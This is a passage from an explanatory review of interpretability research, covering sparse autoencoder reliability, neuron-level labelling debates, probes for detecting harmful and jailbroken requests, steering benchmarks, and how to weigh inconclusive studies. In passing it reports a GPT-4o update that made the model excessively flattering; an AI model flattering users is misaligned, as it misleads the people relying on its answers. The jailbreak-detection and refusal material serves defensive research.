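Even a label that passes every test may describe a feature that exists in only one SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Features also differed across seeds in three language models and several SAE designs. They differed more in TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, than in an older design.

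The labels of the other 70% can still be true, because a direction in the activations that is strong only in text about cars remains so whether or not a second SAE finds it. But the result counts against the stronger claim that an SAE lists the units the model itself uses. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break activations down, but not a complete or universal list.

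Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) think researchers can make SAE features more consistent. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, they pair up the features of two SAEs and average the similarity between the directions in each pair. With suitable design choices, TopK SAEs trained on language models reached 0.80. This doesn't mean that the SAEs share 80% of their features. The average would be 0.80 if every pair had a similarity of 0.80, but also if 70% of pairs were identical and the rest had a similarity of 0.33. The result shows that the inconsistency is partly avoidable, but it can't be compared directly with the 30%.

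The features an SAE finds also depend on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some replaced similar features that were already there, while others improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller SAE had missed.

A bigger SAE isn't necessarily closer to a list of basic units, though. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and it often split them into parts that made sense. A feature for Einstein became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These combinations accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the original directions, so something specific to Einstein probably remained. They suggest choosing the SAE size that suits the task. That is reasonable, but it means the claim "the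 model has a feature for Einstein" is partly about the SAE.

### Absorption

Low recall can also result from the way SAEs learn. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed this in *A is for Absorption* using a property anyone can check, the first letter of a word. They found features that seemed to fire on words starting with S but were silent on particular words, such as "short". A more specific feature was active on those words instead, and it had absorbed the first-letter information, so its direction also represented that the word starts with S.

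An SAE could represent "short" with two features, one for the first letter and one for the word. If the feature for the word also encodes the first letter, the SAE needs only that feature and the reconstruction is just as good. SAE training rewards this because it penalises using many features at once.

Suppose 1,000 words in a test start with S, and the general "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on 50 of them because more specific features have absorbed them. Its recall is 95%, but its precision can still be 100%, with all of its strongest examples fitting the label. Someone using it to detect words that start with S would miss those 50, and collecting more examples of the feature firing would never reveal the gap. Finding it requires starting from words that fit the label and checking whether the feature fires.

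Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of SAEs and concluded that changing their size or sparsity wouldn't solve absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reduced it with a different training method, which requires the first part of the feature list to reconstruct the activations without the rest. General features then can't leave gaps for later, more specific ones to fill. The method made reconstruction slightly less accurate.

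Neurons avoid some of these difficulties because they are part of the network, so nobody has to train a second model to find them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they used neurons to trace circuits. Sparsity matters because neurons might be a bad choice if each behaviour involved huge numbers of them. Individual neurons may still lack meanings that people can describe.

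### Cammarata's claim

For several years most researchers thought that many neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues reported a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts that seldom occur together.

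Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that researchers had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence, including the 2023 study of GPT-2 XL. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model. In 2020 he and his co-authors described it as a neuron for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it responds to a V shape they share. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and the fronts of bullet trains also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

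These examples are better evidence than the original cats and cars, because "cats or cars" gives no reason to expect a response to a pool table. They mostly concern precision. Measuring recall would require a varied set of V shapes, such as arrowheads, open scissors and slices of pizza. If the neuron did not respond to most of them, "V shape" would be too broad. On 30 October Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape connects them. The original label was therefore incomplete, and "V shape" may be incomplete too.

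Cammarata's general explanation for neurons that seem to have several functions is "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron's range spreads to related cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the pairing of "iy" with "do it yourself" was arbitrary.

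If a network combines features because they are related, retraining it from a new random start should often produce similar combinations. Under superposition, where the network packs unrelated features together wherever there is room, the combinations should mostly change.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but 99–100% were in the new version. This suggests that a shortage of neurons wasn't the main reason that layer had been hard to interpret. The result is weaker evidence about language models, which have a different structure and learn from text.

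### From 1.7% to 90%

For language models, the essay compares the 2023 result that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable with an estimate of roughly 90% for Qwen3-32B. Hindustan Times reports a figure between the two, which is more useful because it comes from the same network as the 2023 result.

| | 2023 study | New sample | New audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
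| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |
| What was counted | All 307,200 neurons | 500 neurons chosen at random | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits |
| What it took to pass | A label whose simulated activations had a correlation above 0.7 with the real ones | Just one main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Tools | GPT-4 | Modern AI tools | Modern AI tools |

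GPT-2 XL hasn't changed since 2023, so a change in the network can't explain the rise from 1.7% to 70%. Chance can't either, because with 500 randomly chosen neurons, the margin of error on 70% is about 4 percentage points.

The requirement for passing is a much bigger difference. A correlation of 0.7 means the label accounts for about half of the variation in the neuron's activations. Suppose a neuron responds only to text about the Titanic, and its label is "the Titanic". If the label doesn't help GPT-4 guess how strongly the neuron responds to each word, the correlation might be only 0.5, and the neuron would fail the 2023 test. It would still count as a neuron with one main meaning. The 2023 result therefore showed that 98.3% of neurons lacked a label that passed a demanding test, not that they were polysemantic. A failure could come from the neuron, the labeller or the model making the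 guesses.

In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi calls the essay a solid contribution that is overstated in places, and likewise says it doesn't show a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

The 70% and 90% figures come from different networks and count different units. Suppose 100 neurons have 200 poles, one on each side of each neuron, and 180 of the poles have one main job. The other 20 poles could belong to as few as 10 neurons or as many as 20, so between 80 and 90 neurons have one main job on each side. Even in those neurons, the two jobs may be unrelated. Counting poles is sensible if the network uses them separately, but a share of poles can't be compared directly with a share of neurons.

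The remaining poles in Qwen3-32B are the roughly 7% that have two related jobs and the 2–4% that are not yet understood. Cammarata says these figures depend on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. Looking only at strong activations, in small samples he has studied more closely, he estimates that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think a single score matters much, but he included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

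Tools also affected how neurons were labelled. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated firings came just before the word "boat", but the tool missed this because it used only earlier text. In a frontier model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired on "pr", on some encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained words with "pr". A labeller who couldn't read the encoding would have called the neuron polysemantic.

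Anyone who looks this hard for a common theme may find one in almost any collection of examples. A fairer test is to encode new words, half of them containing "pr", and predict which ones will make the neuron fire.

### Objections to the essay

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. One of his main objections is that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. He also thinks several of its examples still look polysemantic (having more than one meaning).

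The disagreement is partly about what counts as one meaning. A neuron that covers "diy" and "do it yourself" has one meaning if related uses count together and two if they don't. Cammarata replies that the reason meanings share a neuron matters more than their number, since related meanings are easier to study than arbitrary ones. That is a fair point, but the 90% figure still depends on the rule for counting a neuron's uses.

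Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron that recognises pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Correct labels for both neurons wouldn't reveal this danger, because it comes from their combination.

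*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two harsher reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone could label every neuron in a model and still not know how the neurons jointly produce an answer.

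### The technical paper

On 10 November, Goodfire published the technical companion promised in the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper, which Cammarata co-authored, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This isn't the model in the audit, so the results can't confirm the 90%, but they do address most of the ways a label can be wrong.

In one experiment, ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran raised the loss by only 2.9%, so on average the model depends mainly on the strongest activations. But if weak activations were vital in one passage out of a thousand, removing them might hardly change the average loss.

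To study what each neuron means, the researchers grouped its activity by the circuits it takes part in. Most neurons had either a single role or one role with a far larger causal effect than any other. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a more cautious position than the essay's title suggests.

They also tested whether descriptions predict activations. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a good result, but random text is an easy comparison. The labels "ships" and "the Titanic" would both separate passages about the Titanic from random ones. To show which label is better, the test would need to include passages about other ships.

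Accuracy can also hide low recall when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose the neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages where it fires and 95% of those where it doesn't. The judge then says the description fits 590 passages, 95 where the neuron fires and 495 where it doesn't. Recall, the share of these 590 passages in which the neuron fires, is only 16%, even though accuracy is 95%.

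The most demanding test combined prediction with intervention. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues replaced the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be undone, the simulated values would undo about 0.006. This is much better evidence than a plausible label, because it shows that the description captures a good part of what the model uses. The result applies to strong activations, which the researchers define as roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's values.

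testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, responded to both Goodfire texts by raising the question of which prompts researchers test. One original reason for studying networks from the inside was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may not work there, and the published averages don't show whether they do.

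Shone and Dunlap's study, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives some support from outside Goodfire. They looked at what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't measure the share of neurons with one job. The "John" neuron responds to two unrelated topics, so it looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it outputs the same name in both cases. Whether it has one meaning depends on whether the definition refers to its inputs or its output.

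They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent related concepts. So a single readable neuron seldom fully explains an answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap test whether neurons are useful for safety work, a separate question from whether their labels are right.

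### What result would decide the matter?

The quickest way to explain the change from 1.7% to 70% would be to retest the same 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Researchers could write new labels with modern tools, then have one model simulate activations from both the 2023 labels and the new ones. If the 1.7% figure is still about right, 8 or 9 neurons will score above 0.7 with the 2023 labels. If most of the roughly 350 neurons with one main meaning score above 0.7 with the new labels, bad labels were the main problem in 2023. If only a few do, most of the increase came from a looser definition.

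That experiment would explain the numbers but wouldn't settle whether neurons are the right units. To settle that, researchers would have to fix a rule for what counts as one meaning before they looked at any examples, then label neurons, SAE features and random directions without knowing which was which. Random directions are an important control because if a labeller finds a single theme in those too, the theme comes from the labeller. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline in their study.

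The labels would then have to predict the effects of ablation and new data at every level of activation, including near misses and unusual prompts. If neurons clearly beat random directions on all these tests, and did at least as well as SAE features, Cammarata's main claim would be well supported. If they did so only for strong activations, and ablating weak activations changed the model's behaviour on unusual prompts, Nanda's worry about completeness would be justified even if 90% of poles do have one main function.

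## Does practical success show that an explanation is right?

Researchers who disagree about what a neuron or feature means can still ask what an explanation lets them do. On this practical criterion, the better account of a model is the one that helps people predict its behaviour, change it or monitor it for problems, and helps more than simpler methods would:

practical gain = score of the best method that uses the explanation − score of the best method that doesn't

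Suppose a team finds a feature for harmful requests and uses it to catch 95% of them. If an ordinary classifier trained on the same examples catches 97% with no more false alarms, the team's success is mostly evidence that harmful requests are easy to recognise, not that their account of the feature is right.

This simpler method is the baseline. Comparing against it tests whether the explanation adds anything to what people could already do, which a comparison with a random network doesn't.

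### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied this criterion to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by a jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safety training).

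The researchers trained probes on activations from the language model Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including jailbreaks absent from the training set. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a harmful text. They expected probes that used just a few SAE features to do well on this test, because such probes are less able to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

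Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the full activations did better on the new prompts, scoring 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Probes that used about 20 SAE features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

One reason is that an SAE loses information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on new ones.

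The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. While preparing the data, the team noticed that one of the SAE features that best separated the two kinds of prompt responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. SAEs were useful for finding faults in the dataset, though not for the task itself.

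Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority afterwards. They say this experiment alone would not have justified the change, and that they also considered negative results from other groups and known defects such as absorption.

### A test on 113 datasets

One of those other results came from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task they trained five kinds of ordinary probe, picked the one that scored best on validation data, and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the candidates. If SAEs are a useful addition to a researcher's tools, the test score should rise.

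With plenty of balanced data, the process picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers expected SAEs to be more useful in difficult conditions, so they tried very small training sets, rare positive examples and randomly flipped labels. None of these gave SAEs a meaningful advantage. On eight datasets where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example because they were in another language, SAE probes often did worse than a standard linear classifier.

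Their attempt to explain an earlier positive result shows how much depends on the baseline. Bricken and colleagues had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token:

| SAE probe | Ordinary probe | Share of datasets where the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | Last token only | 2.2% |
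| Highest activation in the prompt | Last token only | 19.6% |
| Better of the two methods | Better of last token and a learned weighting of all tokens | 8.7% |

SAE probes seemed to improve greatly when they could use the whole prompt, but more than half of the improvement disappeared once ordinary probes could use it too. The counts are small. The researchers describe a sample of 60 datasets, but the percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46.

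### Steering a model

Steering is a more direct test of a causal claim. Researchers alter a model's activations while it writes to try to make it bring in a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, at two layers of each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE features.

A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and scored steering at that strength on the other half. They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text.

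| Method | Detecting the concept (1 is perfect) | Steering (2 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
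| SAE feature that best detects the concept in training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | Not applicable |

SAEs did far worse than prompting, and worse than subtracting one average from another. Wu and colleagues attribute this at least partly to poor labels, because the automatic labels they used often describe individual words and miss broader ideas.

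Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blame the choice of features instead. They distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that make the model write about it, and find that few features do both. One feature in an early layer fired on the word "primary", but strengthening it didn't make the model write about that concept. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in a later layer scored zero on their measure of response to input, but strengthening it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

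They therefore scored each feature by how much it raised the probability of its associated words after one neutral prompt, and discarded features with low scores. They report that this made SAE steering two to three times better. But much of that gain comes from comparing their results with the AxBench figures instead of their own unfiltered ones:

| Layer of Gemma-2-9B | SAE score in AxBench | Arad and colleagues, no filter | Arad and colleagues, strictest filter |
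|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

At layer 31, three quarters of the improvement was present before any filtering, so that part must come from other differences in the set-up. The filtered scores also appear to cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the scores for rival methods cover all of the concepts.

The most direct challenge to AxBench comes from Jørgensen and Hansen (2026). In *Steering LLMs?*, they replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched each feature to the tag whose posts it fired on most reliably, kept the 50 best matches per site, and steered with those. On several sites, the SAE features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, though still lower than prompting.

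This is good evidence that poor labels had hurt SAEs' performance, but weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting also scored higher on those concepts than it had in AxBench, so the concepts were probably easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

They also found that removing Arad and colleagues' filter made only a modest difference. The two replies therefore agree that AxBench underestimated SAEs but give different reasons. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour were not the best set for steering it.

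### Success without the right explanation

The AxBench results show that a method can succeed without explaining anything about the model. Counting words detects concepts almost as well as a linear probe, even though it doesn't use the model's activations. Prompting steers the model best, but a person can write a good prompt without knowing what happens inside the model.

Success at one task is also weak evidence of success at another. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect a concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score.

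A detector can even succeed for an irrelevant reason. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished human text from ChatGPT text with a score of 0.82. The feature fired mainly on punctuation, and in that dataset the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Someone who looked only at the score might have concluded that the model has a concept of machine-written text.

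Successfully editing a fact in a model does not show where the model stored it. The best-known evidence comes from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), in which Hase and colleagues compared the layers where a form of activation patching suggested a fact was stored with the layers where changing the weights best overwrote it. The patching results did not help predict which layers were best to edit. An edit can work without changing the stored fact if it inserts a new answer somewhere else and later layers pass that answer on.

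Makelov and colleagues' later analysis of the editing method ROME supports the view that a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stored the original fact. Hase and colleagues' editing result therefore doesn't show that patching identified the wrong layers.

Jørgensen and Hansen go too far when they suggest that successful steering confirms the "ground truth" label of a feature. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model, and its success shows only that strengthening the feature makes the model write about the concept. To show that the model uses the feature this way on ordinary text, they would also have to remove it when it is naturally active and check what the model loses.

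Some networks are less prone to this problem. Lee and colleagues describe concept bottleneck models, which researchers train to predict concepts named by experts and then to compute the answer from those concepts. When experts corrected the concepts that one such model had predicted from knee X-rays, its final predictions improved significantly. Unlike ordinary language models, these models must compute the answer from the predicted concepts, so a correction has fewer other ways to improve the answer.

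### A right explanation without a practical gain

An explanation can also be right but have no practical use. The ρ-set account of the permutation networks is one of the best-supported explanations of a trained network, but nobody needs it to find a network's accuracy, because running the network on every input is quick.

An explanation can also fail a practical test because the task requires something the explanation doesn't cover. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" that recognised the English phrase with a score of 0.99. When they translated the test sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, because the feature doesn't fire on the French phrase at all. The label describes the feature's behaviour in English well, but the feature wouldn't suit a user who needed a detector that works in every language.

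Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind the auditing game with hidden objectives, raised a broader objection to the DeepMind experiment. He expects that even a perfect SAE, one that split activations into understandable concepts and left nothing out, might not beat a linear probe on new data. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and they might not, however good the SAE is.

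Smith and colleagues partly accept this. They list several possible reasons for their result, including that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses. But one of the team replied to Marks that a large gap still counts against SAEs, because harmful intent is the kind of thing people want to detect.

Another participant in the discussion with Marks pointed out that the model's own concept may differ slightly from the one in the dataset. If the two agree on 90% of prompts, a feature that tracks the model's concept perfectly will be only 90% accurate on the dataset's labels, and a probe trained on those labels could easily score higher. The participant suggested predicting what the model will do instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That is a better test of an explanation of the model, because a difference between the two concepts would no longer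 lower a correct explanation's score.

Marks proposed a different test, in which people read the features' labels and remove the features that a classifier shouldn't rely on. He and his colleagues had used this approach to stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender, without any data in which gender was labelled separately. The approach uses the meaning of the features, which an ordinary probe doesn't provide. But he acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

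Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, using a language model to judge which features were relevant. On two tasks where the test data differed from the training data, keeping only the most relevant feature raised the score by 0.024 and 0.052, which was only a small part of what the probes had lost on the new data.

### Practical usefulness or full understanding?

These results have contributed to a disagreement about what interpretability research should aim for. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic research, which focuses on measurable safety tasks, from ambitious research, which seeks a complete account of the mechanism.

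In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for the first. They recommend starting from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, trying simple methods first, and measuring progress on tasks with objective results. This guards against plausible explanations that nobody can use. In the DeepMind SAE study, for example, the team had expected SAEs to help, but comparison with a baseline showed that they didn't.

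The weakness of this approach is that a task can reward the wrong thing, as happened with the punctuation feature. Smith and colleagues also found it hard to decide how much to conclude from any one task. A method may fail because the task doesn't suit it, or succeed because researchers chose a task that does. Smith and colleagues say that the few clear successes of SAEs mostly involve narrow problems, such as stopping a model from using regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text) in its code.

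Leo Gao defends the aim of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A central reason is that a fix that works on today's models may fail on later ones, whereas knowledge of the underlying mechanism is more likely to carry over. Smith and colleagues had hoped for a modest version of this benefit, but their SAE probes carried over to new prompts worse than ordinary probes did. That result is evidence only about current SAEs. Testing the larger claim would require a full account of a language model, which nobody has.

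Marks doubts that completeness matters so much. He thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. But he accepts that SAEs have disappointed people who hoped to list everything a model represents and check the list for dangers. That plan fails if the list has gaps, even if SAEs beat every baseline on practical tasks.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject the search for mechanisms more generally. They argue that large models are too complex to reduce to mechanisms people can follow, and that years of effort have produced little of practical value. They prefer to study broader patterns in a model's activations. The success of linear probes fits that preference, and the SAE results support their complaint about practical value. Neither shows that understanding is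 impossible, because the failure of one method doesn't rule out better ones.

Potts (2025) replies to several such criticisms in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts, who also worked on AxBench, points out that people designed neural networks and can inspect them completely, which should make them easier to study than living things. He also disputes the claim that the research has led to no improvements. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better alternatives to the transformer.

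Such examples show that an incomplete finding can be useful. The new designs succeed even though the role of the induction heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit is unexplained, but that success doesn't explain the role.

Potts concedes more on safety. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or any other mechanistic analysis. If he were responsible for assessing a model's risks, he would rely on large-scale behavioural testing for now and invest in interpretability for when those tests are no longer enough.

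### Which claims can a practical test settle?

A practical test can settle a claim about usefulness if the baseline is strong and the test data resemble the intended use. Claims about how the model works usually need other evidence as well.

| Claim | What a practical test can show |
|---|---|
| This feature detects harmful requests better than a linear probe does | Whether the claim is true for the kinds of request tested |
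| Strengthening this feature makes the model write about baseball | Whether it does so at the strengths and on the prompts tested |
| The model uses this feature when it writes about baseball | Little, because steering may create an effect that is absent from ordinary text |
| The model stores this fact in layer 10 | Little, because an edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact |
| This is the only mechanism behind the behaviour | That the claim is false, if the behaviour survives when researchers disable the mechanism |

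A practical failure is most informative about the last claim. Suppose researchers say they have found everything that makes a model give dangerous instructions, and they disable it. If the model still gives such instructions when someone rewords the request, their account was incomplete, even if their method beat every baseline on the original prompts. If the model gives no such instructions in further tests, the researchers have a useful safeguard, but a backup mechanism could still become active on a prompt they haven't tried.

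## How should two inconclusive studies be compared?

When two studies disagree about how a network works and neither is conclusive, the stronger evidence is whichever would have been harder to obtain if the claim behind it were false. A reader can work out which study has it in five steps:

1. Put both claims in the same terms.
2. Check whether the claims conflict.
3. List the rival explanations that each study rules out.
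4. Compare the tests that each claim could have failed.
5. Compare scope, precision and replication.

A score means little until a reader knows which claim it tests and which rival explanations would have scored just as well, so comparing scores comes after establishing both. One study may also be better on one question and worse on another.

### Putting both claims in the same terms

For each study, a reader should write down the network, the inputs, the part of the network studied, what the researchers changed, what they measured, and their claim in one sentence.

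Even basic terms can cause confusion because studies define them differently. Joshi and colleagues call an intervention sufficient if it is enough to shift the output, whereas circuit researchers usually call a set of components sufficient if it preserves the behaviour by itself. Lan and colleagues use "replication" for repeating the exact same study and "reproduction" for repeating it under new conditions, while other researchers reverse the two terms. In *Evaluating Explanations*, "precision" means how narrow an explanation's predictions are, not how often a neuron's label fits.

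Joshi and colleagues recommend stating the exact quantity that would answer the question, which statisticians call the estimand. They illustrate this with a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Question | Evidence that answers it | What the evidence does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go together with refusal? | A probe predicts refusals from the activations | That this layer computes the refusal |
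| Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The refusal rate changes on the tested prompts | That this is the only mechanism, or that the change works on new jailbreaks |
| Would a certain change have made the model refuse this one prompt? | The model refuses that prompt when the change is made | That the change works on other prompts |

Suppose one study reports a probe with 98% accuracy, and another reports an intervention that raises the refusal rate by 20 percentage points. The two numbers measure different quantities, so the first result is not better just because 98 is larger than 20.

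Joshi and colleagues consider claims about single prompts especially hard to verify. Such claims are easier to verify for a network than for a patient in one respect, since researchers can run the same prompt with and without a change to the network. But researchers still have to say what they hold fixed. For example, ablating the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small has a large effect if the backup heads are frozen and a small one if they can change.

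A paper's wording is a poor guide to what its experiments measured, so strong wording is a reason to look up the experiment but doesn't count against the result. Joshi and colleagues found that about half of the claims they coded could be read as stronger than their evidence, but this finding needs care because language models did most of the coding. The model that produced the main figure of 53.5% gave 41.9% when they ran it again with a fixed prompt. Ratings of claim strength from seven models agreed only moderately, and the coding rules treated "may encode" the same as "encodes". One of the papers the researchers used to calibrate the coding made very strong statements, yet several groups had independently replicated its findings. Joshi and colleagues therefore warn against citing their figure as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy.

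### Checking for conflict and listing the rivals

Two claims conflict only if they predict different results for some input or intervention. The neurons in the permutation networks turned out to have both of the patterns described in the two accounts that had seemed incompatible. Two circuits found with different kinds of ablation may not conflict either, because different ablations can test different questions.

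Lee and colleagues give an example of a real conflict that the available data can't reveal. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gender for the doctor, and one neuron makes it choose the masculine "el". The model is biased if the neuron responds to doctors, but the neuron's role is harmless if it responds to men. Suppose every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor. Both explanations then fit perfectly, however much of this data the researchers collect. Sentences about female doctors and male nurses would distinguish the two explanations.

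It helps to look for such a test case before comparing scores, because if nobody can think of one, the disagreement may be only about words.

Next, the reader lists the rival explanations that each study has ruled out, for example by testing a random direction, a network with random weights or a new set of prompts. A study that ran none of these tests may still be right, but it has not ruled out the explanations they address.

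Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if researchers can rule out other explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal.

### How strongly does a result favour a claim?

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours a claim over a particular rival:

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the claim is true / probability of the result if the rival is true

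A ratio of 1 means that the result doesn't help to choose between them. To update a belief, multiply the odds by the ratio:

odds after the study = odds before the study × likelihood ratio

Suppose study A reports that a circuit is highly faithful, which its claim predicts but which a large circuit might well achieve anyway. Study B changes one internal value and gets the particular wrong answer that its claim predicts. In this invented example, each claim has one rival, and each starts at even odds:

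| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the result if the claim is true | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability of the result if the rival is true | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.125 | 6 |
| Belief in the claim afterwards | 0.53 | 0.86 |

Study A's result was more likely under its claim than Study B's was, but it was just as likely under the rival explanation, so it should hardly change how much we believe the claim. Study B's result was less certain in advance, but it would have been surprising if the rival were true, so it is stronger evidence.

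These probabilities are partly a matter of judgement, and the comparison can depend heavily on them. If study B's result had a probability of 0.3 under the rival instead of 0.1, the ratio would be 2 and belief would rise only to 0.67. If that probability were 0.5, belief would rise to 0.55, barely more than for study A. A critic could therefore accept every measurement in study B and still deny that study B is much better than study A.

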